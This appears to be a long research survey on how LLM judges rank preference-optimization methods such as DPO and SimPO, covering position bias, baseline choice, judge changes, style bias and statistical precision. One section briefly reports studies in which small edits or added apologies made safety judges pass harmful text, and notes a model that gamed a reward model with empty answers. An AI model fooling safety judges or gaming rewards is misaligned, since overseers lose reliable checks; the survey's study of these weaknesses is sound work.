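Both formulas put the same model ahead in a direct match, but dropping reversals makes its lead look larger. When two models are each compared with a common baseline, the formulas can rank them differently. Suppose A's figures come from such a comparison, and a rival has 52 wins, 41 losses and 7 reversals against the same baseline. The rival leads by 55.5% to 55.0% if reversals count as half a win, but A leads by 57.1% to 55.9% if they are dropped. Counting reversals as half a win treats the undecided pairs as equal in quality, while dropping them assumes a better judge would have split them in the same proportion as the rest. Either may be reasonable, but a paper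 needs to state which it used.

Randomizing the order of the two responses requires half as many judgments as judging each pair in both orders. The judge's position bias still cancels on average, but the win rate becomes noisier. Always showing the baseline first exposes every candidate to the same bias, which distorts the ranking less than the win rates. The ranking can still change, because the bias shifts the win rate more for a model with many close pairs than for one with few.

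Soumik found that judges can be sensitive to order even when they show no clear bias. On pairs of identical answers, where a judge should call a tie, all five judges had a net preference of 0.04 or less for either position. But when Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 judge MT-Bench answers in both orders and counted reversals as ties, 32.8% of its verdicts were ties. Judges can easily recognize identical answers as equal, but find it much harder to choose consistently between different answers of similar quality.

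Changing the prompt raised Claude's agreement with people more than the swap did. The swap alone raised agreement from 58.0% to 58.8%. Combining it with a prompt that asked for step-by-step analysis and scores on several criteria raised agreement to 69.5% and reduced ties to 12.5%.

On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, judges scored lower when they judged each pair in both orders. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. This scoring counts a tie as a mistake, so a judge that is right in only one order gets no credit. A win rate that counts the tie as half a win would lose nothing on average compared with judging once in random order.

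### Non-transitive verdicts and the choice of baseline

Judges' preferences are not always transitive. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or contradictory ties, in which A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 15.2% of the small groups of answers contained one or the other.

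Contradictory ties were the more common of the two, partly because of the remedy for position bias. Wang and colleagues had the judge compare each pair in both orders and recorded every reversal as a tie. Suppose A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C. If the judge can't reliably detect either small difference, it will reverse both verdicts, but it may still detect the larger difference between A and C. Two ties and a win then break the rule, even though the judge's order of preference is sensible. When the researchers instead added up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over both orders, the rate fell to 4.4%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found a correlation of 0.93 between how often judges broke the rule and how often they reversed their verdicts, and treats the two mostly as signs of the same indecision.

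A ranking can depend on the baseline even if the judge's verdicts are consistent on every prompt. Suppose a judge ranks three models' answers as follows.

| Prompt | Best answer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on two prompts out of three. But a benchmark that uses C as the baseline would rank B first, because B's win rate against C is 67% and A's is 33%. This can happen whenever training methods help with different kinds of prompt, and a more accurate judge would not prevent it.

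The ranking can also change with the strength of the baseline. Suppose one method makes a model give excellent answers to 20% of prompts and poor answers to the rest, while another makes it give decent answers to all of them. Against a baseline whose answers are between decent and excellent, the first method wins 20% of the time and the second never wins. Against a baseline whose answers are between poor and decent, the first still wins 20% of the time, but the second always wins. A strong baseline therefore favors a method that is occasionally excellent over one that is consistently decent, and a weak baseline does the opposite. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both compare small open models with much stronger ones, so their rankings depend mostly on the prompts where a small model does unusually well.

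### Prompts and rating scales

Researchers usually write the judge's instructions by intuition. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested how such choices affect the judgments of ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In two tasks, the judges rated how positive or how toxic sentences were, and the study compared their ratings with people's. Each of these tasks used 120 designs, combining the ten judges with four rating scales and three levels of detail in the prompt. In a third task, the judges were given the correct answers to very hard exam questions and marked 600 responses as right or wrong.

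The overall results were fairly stable. Average ratings differed from the human ones by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, and the judges marked 96.5% of the exam answers correctly. But changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. Most of the shift came from a scale from −3 to 3, probably because judges treated zero as "neutral" rather than moderately toxic.

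The judges' leniency varied much more than their accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and switching models could change it by 56.1 percentage points. The judges made so few mistakes that these large percentage changes involve few answers. At the average accuracy, a judge makes 21 mistakes in 600 answers. It would wrongly accept about 17 answers with the shortest prompt and about 11 with the longest.

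A lenient judge need not change a ranking. If a model is right on a share $c$ of questions and the judge accepts a share $e$ of its wrong answers, then, ignoring correct answers that the judge rejects, its score is

$$c+e(1-c)$$

If a judge accepts a fraction $e=0.2$ of wrong answers, true accuracies of 60% and 50% become 68% and 60%, so the order stays the same. The order can change if different judges score the two models. A strict judge with $e=0$ would give the better model 60%, while a lenient one with $e=0.3$ would give the worse model 65%. Researchers take this risk when they copy an older method's score from another paper instead of judging its answers again.

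Changing only the judge model changed 36.5% of verdicts on the 47 exam answers that divided the judges most. These difficult cases are probably a better guide to comparisons between similar models than the average over all 600 answers. The judges were about as accurate with low reasoning effort as with medium effort. The experiment did not include pairwise comparisons or training methods. It may also make the judges look more accurate than they are, because the researchers partly used the judges' own majority verdicts to decide which answers were correct.

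Scoring answers one at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order of the options in the scoring guide can also affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared scores from a fixed order of options with scores averaged over balanced orders. Even for the least biased judge, the answer with the highest score changed on 21% to 38% of prompts, depending on the dataset.

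Scores and direct comparisons can also disagree. In the TrustJudge experiments, Llama 3.1 70B's scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its own pairwise verdicts in 23.3% of cases. These include pairs where the judge gave both answers the same score but preferred one in a direct comparison. Some of the conflict therefore arises because a five-point scale misses small differences, and finer scores based on the judge's probabilities reduced the conflict rate to 14.9%.

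Testing one prompt more thoroughly cannot replace trying others. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calculated a standard reliability statistic for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 180 short answers. It was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 for error-free verdicts, because the statistic depended mostly on the set of answers. Zhu concludes that researchers have to vary the prompt's wording to find out how much it matters, because verdicts from one judge with one prompt cannot show this.

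### Changing the judge

Meng and colleagues had both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grade their models on MT-Bench, which is a small test of whether the ranking depends on the judge. For the models trained from the base version of Llama 3 8B, GPT-4's grades averaged about 1.2 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4 Turbo gave its top score, 6.6, to both SimPO and R-DPO, a version of DPO that penalizes length. GPT-4 ranked KTO first with 7.8 and R-DPO sixth with 7.5. The SFT model came last with both judges.

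These differences among the preference methods are only tenths of a point, and the researchers suspect that small gaps on MT-Bench are due to chance. The two judges agreed that preference optimization had improved the model but not on which method was best, which is about what one would expect from related judges.

Which judge is most accurate depends on the test. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges by agreement with the correct labels, corrected for chance. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct. More than half of the judges moved at least four places between benchmarks.

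### Re-judging the SimPO models

One change of judge happened because a company withdrew a model. Meng and colleagues tested methods in four settings, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. SimPO's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.6 to 4.8 points above the next-best method's in every setting. On Arena-Hard, SimPO came first in three settings, and every preference method scored above the SFT model in all four.

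Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, wanted to test their method, a version of DPO that adjusts $\beta$ during training, on Arena-Hard, but OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that served as the original judge. To see how much this mattered, they had GPT-4.1 judge the Llama 3 8B models that Meng and colleagues had released for the base setting. They used both Arena-Hard v0.1, the version in the SimPO paper, and the hard prompts of v2.0, which uses o3-mini as the baseline.

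The table sets their results beside the original ones. CPO, IPO and SLiC-HF are other methods that learn from preference pairs.

| Model | v0.1, GPT-4 Turbo (original) | v0.1, GPT-4.1 | Change, points | v2.0, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3% | 26.4% | +23.1 | 9.2% |
| CPO | 5.8% | 22.4% | +16.6 | 7.4% |
| SimPO | 23.4% | 20.1% | −3.3 | 1.8% |
| DPO | 15.9% | 16.3% | +0.4 | 2.3% |
| R-DPO | 17.2% | 14.5% | −2.7 | 1.4% |
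| IPO | 17.8% | 13.4% | −4.4 | 1.4% |
| ORPO | 10.8% | 12.4% | +1.6 | 1.1% |
| KTO | 12.5% | 10.3% | −2.2 | 0.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0% | 7.7% | +1.7 | 0.5% |

The SFT model went from last place to first, so every preference method now scored below the model it started from. On v0.1, the rank correlation between the old and new results is −0.15, so the two orders are almost unrelated. But most of the disagreement comes from SFT and CPO, which gained 23 and 17 points, while every other model moved by less than five. Without those two, the correlation is 0.82.

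SimPO still beat DPO on v0.1, as the SimPO paper claimed. Its lead fell from 7.5 points to 3.8, but the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores do not overlap. DPO led by half a point on v2.0, where the intervals overlap and both models lost almost every comparison with o3-mini. The paper's more basic claim, that preference optimization improved the SFT model, failed in both tests.

### What could explain the reversal?

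The benchmark version doesn't explain the reversal, because the reversal appeared in the first new test, which used v0.1 and the same baseline as before. The second test changed both the prompts and the baseline but produced almost the same ranking as the first (rank correlation 0.98). The SFT model's rise therefore had little to do with the particular prompts or baseline.

The change of judge is the most obvious explanation for the SFT and CPO gains, but GPT-4.1 would have to score those two models' answers far higher than GPT-4 Turbo did while scoring the other seven models about the same. A judge that was simply stricter or more lenient would have moved all the scores in the same direction. The SFT and CPO models may share some feature that the others lack, but neither paper identifies one. CPO's loss includes an imitation term like SFT's, but so do the losses of ORPO and SLiC-HF, whose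 scores barely changed. CPO also tends to produce long answers, but a preference for length would explain the SFT model's gain only if its answers were long too.

The models also had to produce new answers, which may have changed the result. For Arena-Hard, Meng and colleagues had each model choose its most probable next word. Qu and colleagues do not state their settings for the new test. A different limit on answer length or a different prompt template could help some models and harm others.

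The two papers' results on GSM8K, a school mathematics test scored against known answers rather than by a judge, suggest that such settings can matter a great deal. For Llama 3 8B, Meng and colleagues reported 46.3% for the SFT model, 38.7% for DPO and 31.5% for SimPO. They thought a mismatched chat template might partly explain the decline. Qu and colleagues trained their own versions and measured 49.2%, 55.0% and 52.5%, so preference optimization seemed to help. They also tested the released SimPO models with their own procedure and reported results highly similar to those for their own versions. If that holds for GSM8K, the test procedure determined whether preference optimization appeared to harm the model's mathematics.

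The SFT model's new score of 26.4% is also surprisingly high. Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which had much more extensive post-training, scored 22.3% with the original judge. Scores from different judges aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't prove that anything went wrong. If there was an error, it could also have been in the original run, where the SFT model's 3.3% may have been too low.

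We can't tell from the published figures whether the judge or the generation settings changed the ranking, because both may have changed. If the original answers still exist, researchers could find out fairly cheaply by having GPT-4.1 judge them and comparing the result with the two published sets of scores. If the SFT model came first again, the new judge would explain the change, and if it came last, the new answers would. The retired model isn't needed, because the SimPO paper already reports its verdicts on the original answers.

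Qu and colleagues conclude only that results from the updated set-ups may not be directly comparable with those from the original one. They do not claim that SFT is better than preference optimization. Human votes on Chatbot Arena support their caution. The Gemma 2 model that Meng and colleagues trained with SimPO ranked 25th there, while the model it started from ranked 36th. This shows that people can prefer a model trained with SimPO to its starting point, but it doesn't settle the Llama 3 case, because the starting model was different and the preference data came from a stronger reward model.

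The decision to leave Arena-Hard out of the main evaluation is harder to assess. Old scores can't be used for comparison because their judge was retired, but GPT-4.1 could judge every method in a new comparison. Qu and colleagues relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, where their method, LSC-DPO, came first or tied for first and most preference methods beat SFT. They disclosed the conflicting Arena-Hard results in an appendix, which is more than many papers do, but they published no Arena-Hard score for LSC-DPO, so readers can't tell how it would have done on that benchmark.

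AlpacaEval 2 has the same problem, since its standard judge is the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI retired. Qu and colleagues say they followed the benchmark's official settings but do not name the judge, so they may have run the tests before the retirement or used a substitute. Companies also sometimes update hosted models without notice, so a judge can change even while it remains available. A new paper can avoid this by generating new answers from every method, including the SFT model, and having one judge compare them all within a short period. If that judge is an open model whose weights the researchers keep, others could also repeat the comparison years later.

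## Does a higher win rate mean a safer and more honest model?

A ranking of training methods could stay the same under every change of judge, prompt and baseline and still measure the wrong thing. Such a ranking would be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements give the same result, but it would lack what social scientists call construct validity, meaning that a score measures the quality its users take it to measure.

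*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to judges, using a framework that divides construct validity into seven parts. One part is convergent validity, which means that a score agrees with an accepted measure of the same quality. Early work defended judges mainly by showing this kind of agreement with human ratings. That evidence supports reading a win rate as a measure of what people prefer, but a claim that a method makes models safer or more honest needs other evidence. The win rate would have to predict results on tests of those qualities (predictive validity), and it should not mostly reflect something else, such as a pleasant tone (discriminant validity).

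### What drives the overall verdict?

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (ICLR 2025), Feuer and colleagues looked for this evidence by first comparing how eight leading models scored on four benchmarks. HELM and LiveBench, two collections of questions with known answers, correlated at 0.94, but Arena-Hard correlated at only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. Human votes on Chatbot Arena also correlated only moderately with HELM (0.68) and LiveBench (0.65), so some of the gap is probably due to the difference between what people like and what a test can mark as right or wrong, rather than a fault in the judge.

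The researchers then rewrote Arena-Hard's judge prompt so that the judge had to compare the two answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. They did not tell the judge which criterion mattered most. Four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored a group of models this way. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over the four judges.

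| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The prompt defined "style" as varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone, not as length or markdown, and it instructed the judge to penalize long lists and stock introductions.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly give style more weight than correctness, but the correlations alone do not prove this. The models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT, and across such a wide range, most qualities improve together. A judge might also form a general impression of an answer and report it under "style", the vaguest of the five headings. The researchers' analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments fits that explanation, because correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally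 on one shared factor.

In the same analysis, the shared factors explained only 4% of the variation in safety verdicts, so safety was almost unrelated to everything else the judge assessed. This is unsurprising because Arena-Hard's prompts are mostly technical, and two answers to a programming question seldom differ in safety.

A second experiment tested more directly what influences the judge's decisions. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their highest-scoring model, a version of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO, made one kind of change at a time to all of them, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

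| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The losses are relative to the original score, so a model that started at 40% would fall to 34.8% with an error in every answer and to 1.6% with sarcasm.

Some changes were more severe than others. In the paper's example, a user asks for help building a chatbot that answers questions from two kinds of file, and the model gives a long plan. To make the plan wrong, the researchers reversed one tip so that it recommended formatting the data inconsistently. The sarcastic version mocked the user throughout. Many people would also prefer the plan with one bad tip to the sarcastic one. For the concise version, the researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to remove helpful tips and code comments, so those answers lost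 content as well as words.

Even so, the 13% figure is a serious problem for anyone who reads a win rate as a measure of honesty. Every answer contained a new error, yet the model kept most of its score. A training method that made a model slightly less accurate but more agreeable could easily get a higher win rate. Not every superficial feature raised the score, though. When the researchers added academic references to a model's answers, its score fell by almost half.

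### What DPO changed besides the win rate

To measure progress without a judge, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 items with known answers. It gives a model separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then tested versions of Llama 3 8B trained on three different SFT datasets, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback.

| SFT data | Stage | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
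|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| | SFT + DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| | SFT + DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| | SFT + DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

On Magpie data, DPO more than doubled the Arena-Hard score, while safety rose by 5.0 points and world knowledge fell by 1.8. World knowledge also fell on the other two datasets, but safety hardly changed. No change in instruction following was larger than its margin of error of about 3.5 points. The margins are about 0.5 points for world knowledge and 0.3 for safety.

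For UltraChat, even the direction of the safety change is uncertain. A second table in the paper gives the DPO model a safety score of 46.8, below the SFT model's 47.9. It also gives the SFT model an Arena-Hard score of 4.4 instead of 9.2.

The judge's scores and the test results conflict most clearly for two models trained without preference optimization. The Tulu SFT model beat the Magpie SFT model on all three parts of SOS-Bench by more than the margins of error, but the judge gave the Magpie model a score four times as high as the Tulu model's.

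Feuer and colleagues also compared five preference optimization methods, all starting from the UltraChat model. Of their comparisons, this one is most like those in papers that introduce new methods.

| Method | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 15.7 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
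| R-DPO | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 10.6 |

In this experiment, the five methods' ranking on Arena-Hard is nearly the reverse of their rankings on world knowledge and instruction following (rank correlation −0.9 for each). With five methods, a reversal this complete would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and most of the differences in instruction following are within the margin of error. Safety neither rises nor falls consistently with win rate. IPO has the highest win rate and the best safety score, but ORPO raised the win rate from 4.4 to 11.5 and lowered safety by 4.8 points.

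### Does SOS-Bench measure honesty and safety?

The paper's own measure of honesty also needs to be validated. Feuer and colleagues count a model as more honest if it scores higher on world knowledge. They argue that a model cannot tell the truth without knowledge of it, though they accept that honesty involves more than knowledge.

A knowledge test leaves out most of what people mean by honesty. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and confidently invents answers to the rest. Another answers 55% correctly and responds "I don't know" to the rest. The first model scores higher on a knowledge test, even though 40% of its answers are false and none of the second model's are. A model can also give a false answer when it has learned the correct one, for example to flatter the user, and a knowledge test would not reveal this.

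The category also includes tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning, so it measures more than knowledge. The 1.8-point fall after DPO may mean that the model became worse at mathematics or that it stopped giving answers in the format the test requires. Such formatting details can affect a score more than the training method does. When Feuer and colleagues ran one Mistral-7B model with three chat templates, which mark where the user's message ends and the model's begins, its LiveBench averages were 14.1, 11.8 and 3.8.

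SOS-Bench's safety score combines very different things. BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, supplies about 45% of the safety items. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and SOS-Bench counts wrong answers as safe. A model that lost some knowledge of biology would therefore score lower on world knowledge and higher on safety. This may be the right way to score dangerous knowledge, but it has little to do with whether a model behaves well.

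The judges are also old. Arena-Hard's standard judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, and the newest of the four judges in the criteria experiment dates from October 2024. A current model would probably catch more of the planted errors. The SOS-Bench scores don't depend on the judge, so a newer one wouldn't change the drop in world knowledge. It is unknown how strongly a current judge would still favor the Magpie model.

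### Win rates and general accuracy in newer experiments

Later work has compared win rates from newer judges with results on verifiable benchmarks. Najafi and Fyshe (2025) introduced MMPO in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*. MMPO combines a DPO-like term with one that raises the probability of both answers in a pair, usually with more weight on the preferred one. They trained models of four sizes for five passes over the data, with three values of $\beta$ for each method, and tested them after every pass.

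The win rate is each model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score against its own SFT version, averaged over two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy is the average over ten multiple-choice tests. For each of the three larger model sizes, the table compares the version with the highest win rate to the most accurate version.

| Model and method | Highest win rate | Accuracy of that version | Highest accuracy | Win rate of that version |
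|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M, DPO | 71.8% | 35.0% | 36.6% | 57.1% |
| 360M, MMPO | 67.5% | 36.5% | 36.6% | 66.5% |
| 1B, DPO | 51.5% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 46.6% |
| 1B, MMPO | 67.3% | 43.9% | 46.7% | 64.0% |
| 8B, DPO | 64.5% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 64.0% |
| 8B, MMPO | 63.4% | 54.8% | 56.4% | 57.1% |

For the 360-million-parameter model, DPO reached the highest win rate, but that version was 1.5 points less accurate than MMPO's best. Najafi and Fyshe present this as an advantage of their method. But on the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO beat MMPO on both measures, so DPO does not always trade accuracy for a higher win rate.

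The version with the highest win rate can never be more accurate than the most accurate version, so only the size of the accuracy gap between them is informative. For DPO on the largest model, the version with the highest win rate beat the most accurate version by half a point on win rate but was 1.8 points less accurate. A researcher who chose by win rate alone would have lost that accuracy without noticing. The results for the 360M model deserve less weight, because random guessing on these ten tests would score about 29%.

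*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) found that the conflict between win rate and test accuracy depends on the judge. The study used online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a judge marks the better ones. The same judge also determined the win rate against the SFT model. On prompts about harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B trained with a small, weak reward model as the judge won 97.9% of comparisons, but its accuracy on seven standard tests fell by 5.3 points. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it won 85.1% and its accuracy rose by half a point. A better judge seems to prevent the worst losses in accuracy.

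The win rate was still not a good guide to accuracy. Oh and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which answer pairs to train on: at random, or by a rule meant to find the most informative pairs. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random choice had the higher win rate on all three models tested, but the rule had the better change in accuracy on all three. On Llama 3.2 3B, random choice had a win rate of 85.5% and raised accuracy by 0.1 points, while the rule had a win rate of 78.5% and raised accuracy by 1.2 points. These accuracy gains are small and come from three training runs each.

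Neither experiment measured whether the models became safer or more honest. Even in the harmlessness experiment, harmlessness was just one of six criteria in GPT-5-mini's instructions, so the win rate could have risen without any improvement in safety.

### Scoring safety and accuracy separately

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student workshop paper at the EACL conference, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) asked a judge for a separate verdict on each quality. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on a mixture of general and safety-related preference data. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, compared each answer with a reference answer on factuality, conciseness, safety and other criteria. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2 for every method except PPO.

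The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a request it should have refused, according to the judge. Neither set of requests was in the training data.

| Method | LLaMA-7B, BeaverTails | LLaMA-7B, DataAdvisor | Qwen2, BeaverTails | Qwen2, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.9% | 2.0% | not tested | not tested |
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% | 42.4% | 42.1% |
| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
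| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% | 47.6% | 59.8% |

These gaps are far larger than the few points that usually separate methods on AlpacaEval 2. But DPO was much safer than KTO on LLaMA-7B and much less safe on Qwen2. A paper that tested only one of these starting models would have drawn a confident conclusion that results from the other contradict. ORPO came last on both, as it did for safety in Feuer and colleagues' comparison.

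The ranking of the methods also depended on which quality was judged. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the judge found KTO's and DPO's answers at least as factual as the reference 66.9% and 66.2% of the time, compared with 58.9% for PPO. DPO did worst on conciseness, at 25.6%. The paper concludes that PPO best combines brevity with constructive refusals, but its tables are inconsistent on PPO's conciseness. At a lower randomness setting, one table lists 58.4% of PPO's answers as at least as concise as the reference, while another implies 17.1%.

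Janiak and colleagues did not report an overall win rate, so we can't tell from their experiment whether win rate would have predicted safety, but a single number would have hidden large differences in their results.

The reliability of these scores depends on how well the judge recognizes harmful answers. Three experts made 1,920 comparisons using the same criteria. The judge agreed with them 98.4% of the time on whether a model had given a harmful answer, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness. However, the experts checked answers from four systems that are not in the table. If those systems refused nearly all harmful requests, high agreement on safety would be easy to reach. Two raters who each labeled 98% of answers safe at random would agree about 96% of the time. The LLaMA-7B models gave many more harmful answers, so a fair check would have used their answers.

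Judges agreed more on some criteria than on others. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B agreed more than 99% of the time on safety, but about half the time on conciseness. On whether a model had wrongly refused a harmless request, GPT-4o agreed with Llama at least 98.8% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini agreed with Llama only about half the time. The measurement of excessive refusals therefore depended heavily on the choice of judge.

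### Can judges recognize unsafe and overconfident answers?

Companies also use language models as safety judges to screen users' requests and models' replies. Chehbouni and colleagues describe two studies that tried to mislead such judges. Eiras and colleagues found that small changes to harmful answers could, in the worst case, make a judge accept 100% of them as harmless. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that adding an apology could make unsafe text pass as safe. Although these attempts were deliberate, they matter for comparing training methods because preference optimization also changes how a model phrases things. If one method teaches a model to apologize more, a safety judge might score it as safer even when it gives the same dangerous information.

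In one run, Oh and colleagues used Beaver, a reward model from safety research. Gemma 2B ended up returning only empty answers, yet its win rate rose above 70%.

One useful test of how well a judge assesses honesty is whether it notices when a claim goes further than the evidence. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on this using scientific claims. They made small edits that should lower a claim's grade. Some widened its scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain by removing words like "may" or adding "consistently". As a control, they changed the formatting, tone or word order without changing what the claim said. Three people checked each edit, and the researchers kept only those that a majority judged to have the intended effect.

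The judges graded each claim on a scale, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts with a cutoff that kept at least 90% of verdicts stable under the control edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the control edits, but they changed for only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach. Verdicts changed less often when an edit added certainty (21.0% of removed hedges) than when it widened a claim's scope (44.5% of strengthened quantifiers, such as "some" becoming "all").

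The strict cutoff probably makes the judges look worse than they are, because a judge could lower its grade a little without crossing the cutoff. A judge that saw both versions side by side might also do better. But the result differs from Feuer and colleagues' in that these judges were hardly affected by formatting or tone, and they still missed most of the changes in substance. Removing a judge's stylistic biases would therefore not be enough to make it a good judge of honesty. Such a judge might barely penalize a training method that taught a model to drop its hedges.

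Agreement with human votes may not reveal this weakness. Chen and colleagues found that a simple predictor that saw only the surface form of two answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore match many of the votes without checking whether anything in the answers was true. The votes could still be right, since a longer or better organized answer is often better.

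### The case for judges with explicit criteria

The strongest argument for judges is that much of what people want from an assistant can't be checked against an answer key. SOS-Bench can't measure whether a condolence letter is tactful or an explanation suits a beginner. Tests with known answers can also miss improvements that users notice, as MMLU did with early chat models. Feuer and colleagues accept that predicting average human preferences has some value, but they object to treating that prediction as the main measure of alignment.

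Judges may do better when researchers ask them a more specific question than which answer is better. In the *EUDAIMONIA* study, for example, the judge checked responses against one rule at a time. The safety agreement that Janiak and colleagues report also supports this, despite the doubts about their sample.

But adding criteria to the prompt is not enough. Feuer and colleagues added them, and the overall verdict still followed style. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite work by Hu and colleagues in which models often applied criteria differently from how the prompt defined them, and mixed up separate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

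One problem is that an overall verdict depends on how much weight the judge gives each criterion. Suppose model A scores 70 for correctness and 50 for style, and model B scores 60 and 65. If both criteria count equally, B wins by 62.5 to 60. If correctness counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 64 to 61.5. Both weightings are defensible, but a reader who sees only the verdict can't tell which one the judge used, or whether it used the same one on every prompt.

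Researchers can avoid this by asking the judge about each criterion separately and publishing each score. Readers could then see when the overall win rate rose but safety fell, as with ORPO, and decide whether the method had improved the model. Researchers would still need to check the separate scores against human judgments, using answers from the models being compared and including enough harmful or false ones to show whether the judge can find them.

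## Are the differences between methods large enough to measure?

Even a judge that had no biases and always recognized the better answer would compare only two trained models on one list of prompts, while the papers that rely on it make claims about training methods. Three things besides the method can create a gap between two win rates. A different list of prompts would give somewhat different scores. Repeating the training with another random seed, which determines such things as the order of the training data, would produce a slightly different model. The gap can also depend on how researchers tune each method's settings, such as DPO's $\beta$ and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model.

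### How precise is a win rate?

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of the requests people might make. If a model wins a share $p$ of $n$ comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. At a win rate of 50%, the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 give a margin of ±3.5 points, and the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard give ±4.4. Arena-Hard's second judgment of each pair adds no new prompt.

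Low win rates have smaller standard errors, but the gaps between methods are often smaller too. Pang and colleagues published the standard errors that AlpacaEval 2 calculated for their models. With Mistral-7B, SimPO had a raw win rate of 5.5% and DPO 4.7%, each with a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With Llama 3, DPO had 16.8% and SimPO 13.2%, a gap just outside the margin of error for two independent scores.

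A difference between two independent scores is noisier than either score. For two methods with win rates near 50% that are 2 points apart, the margin of error shrinks to the size of the gap at

$$n = 2\times 0.25\times\left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 4{,}800$$

prompts. Even then, an experiment would detect the gap only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 9,800 prompts.

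The scores are not really independent, because both models answer the same prompts and face the same baseline answers. When the baseline's answer is unusually good, both models will probably lose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends subtracting the two scores prompt by prompt. The standard error of the average difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

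where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. With $r=0.5$, the 4,800 prompts fall to 2,400.

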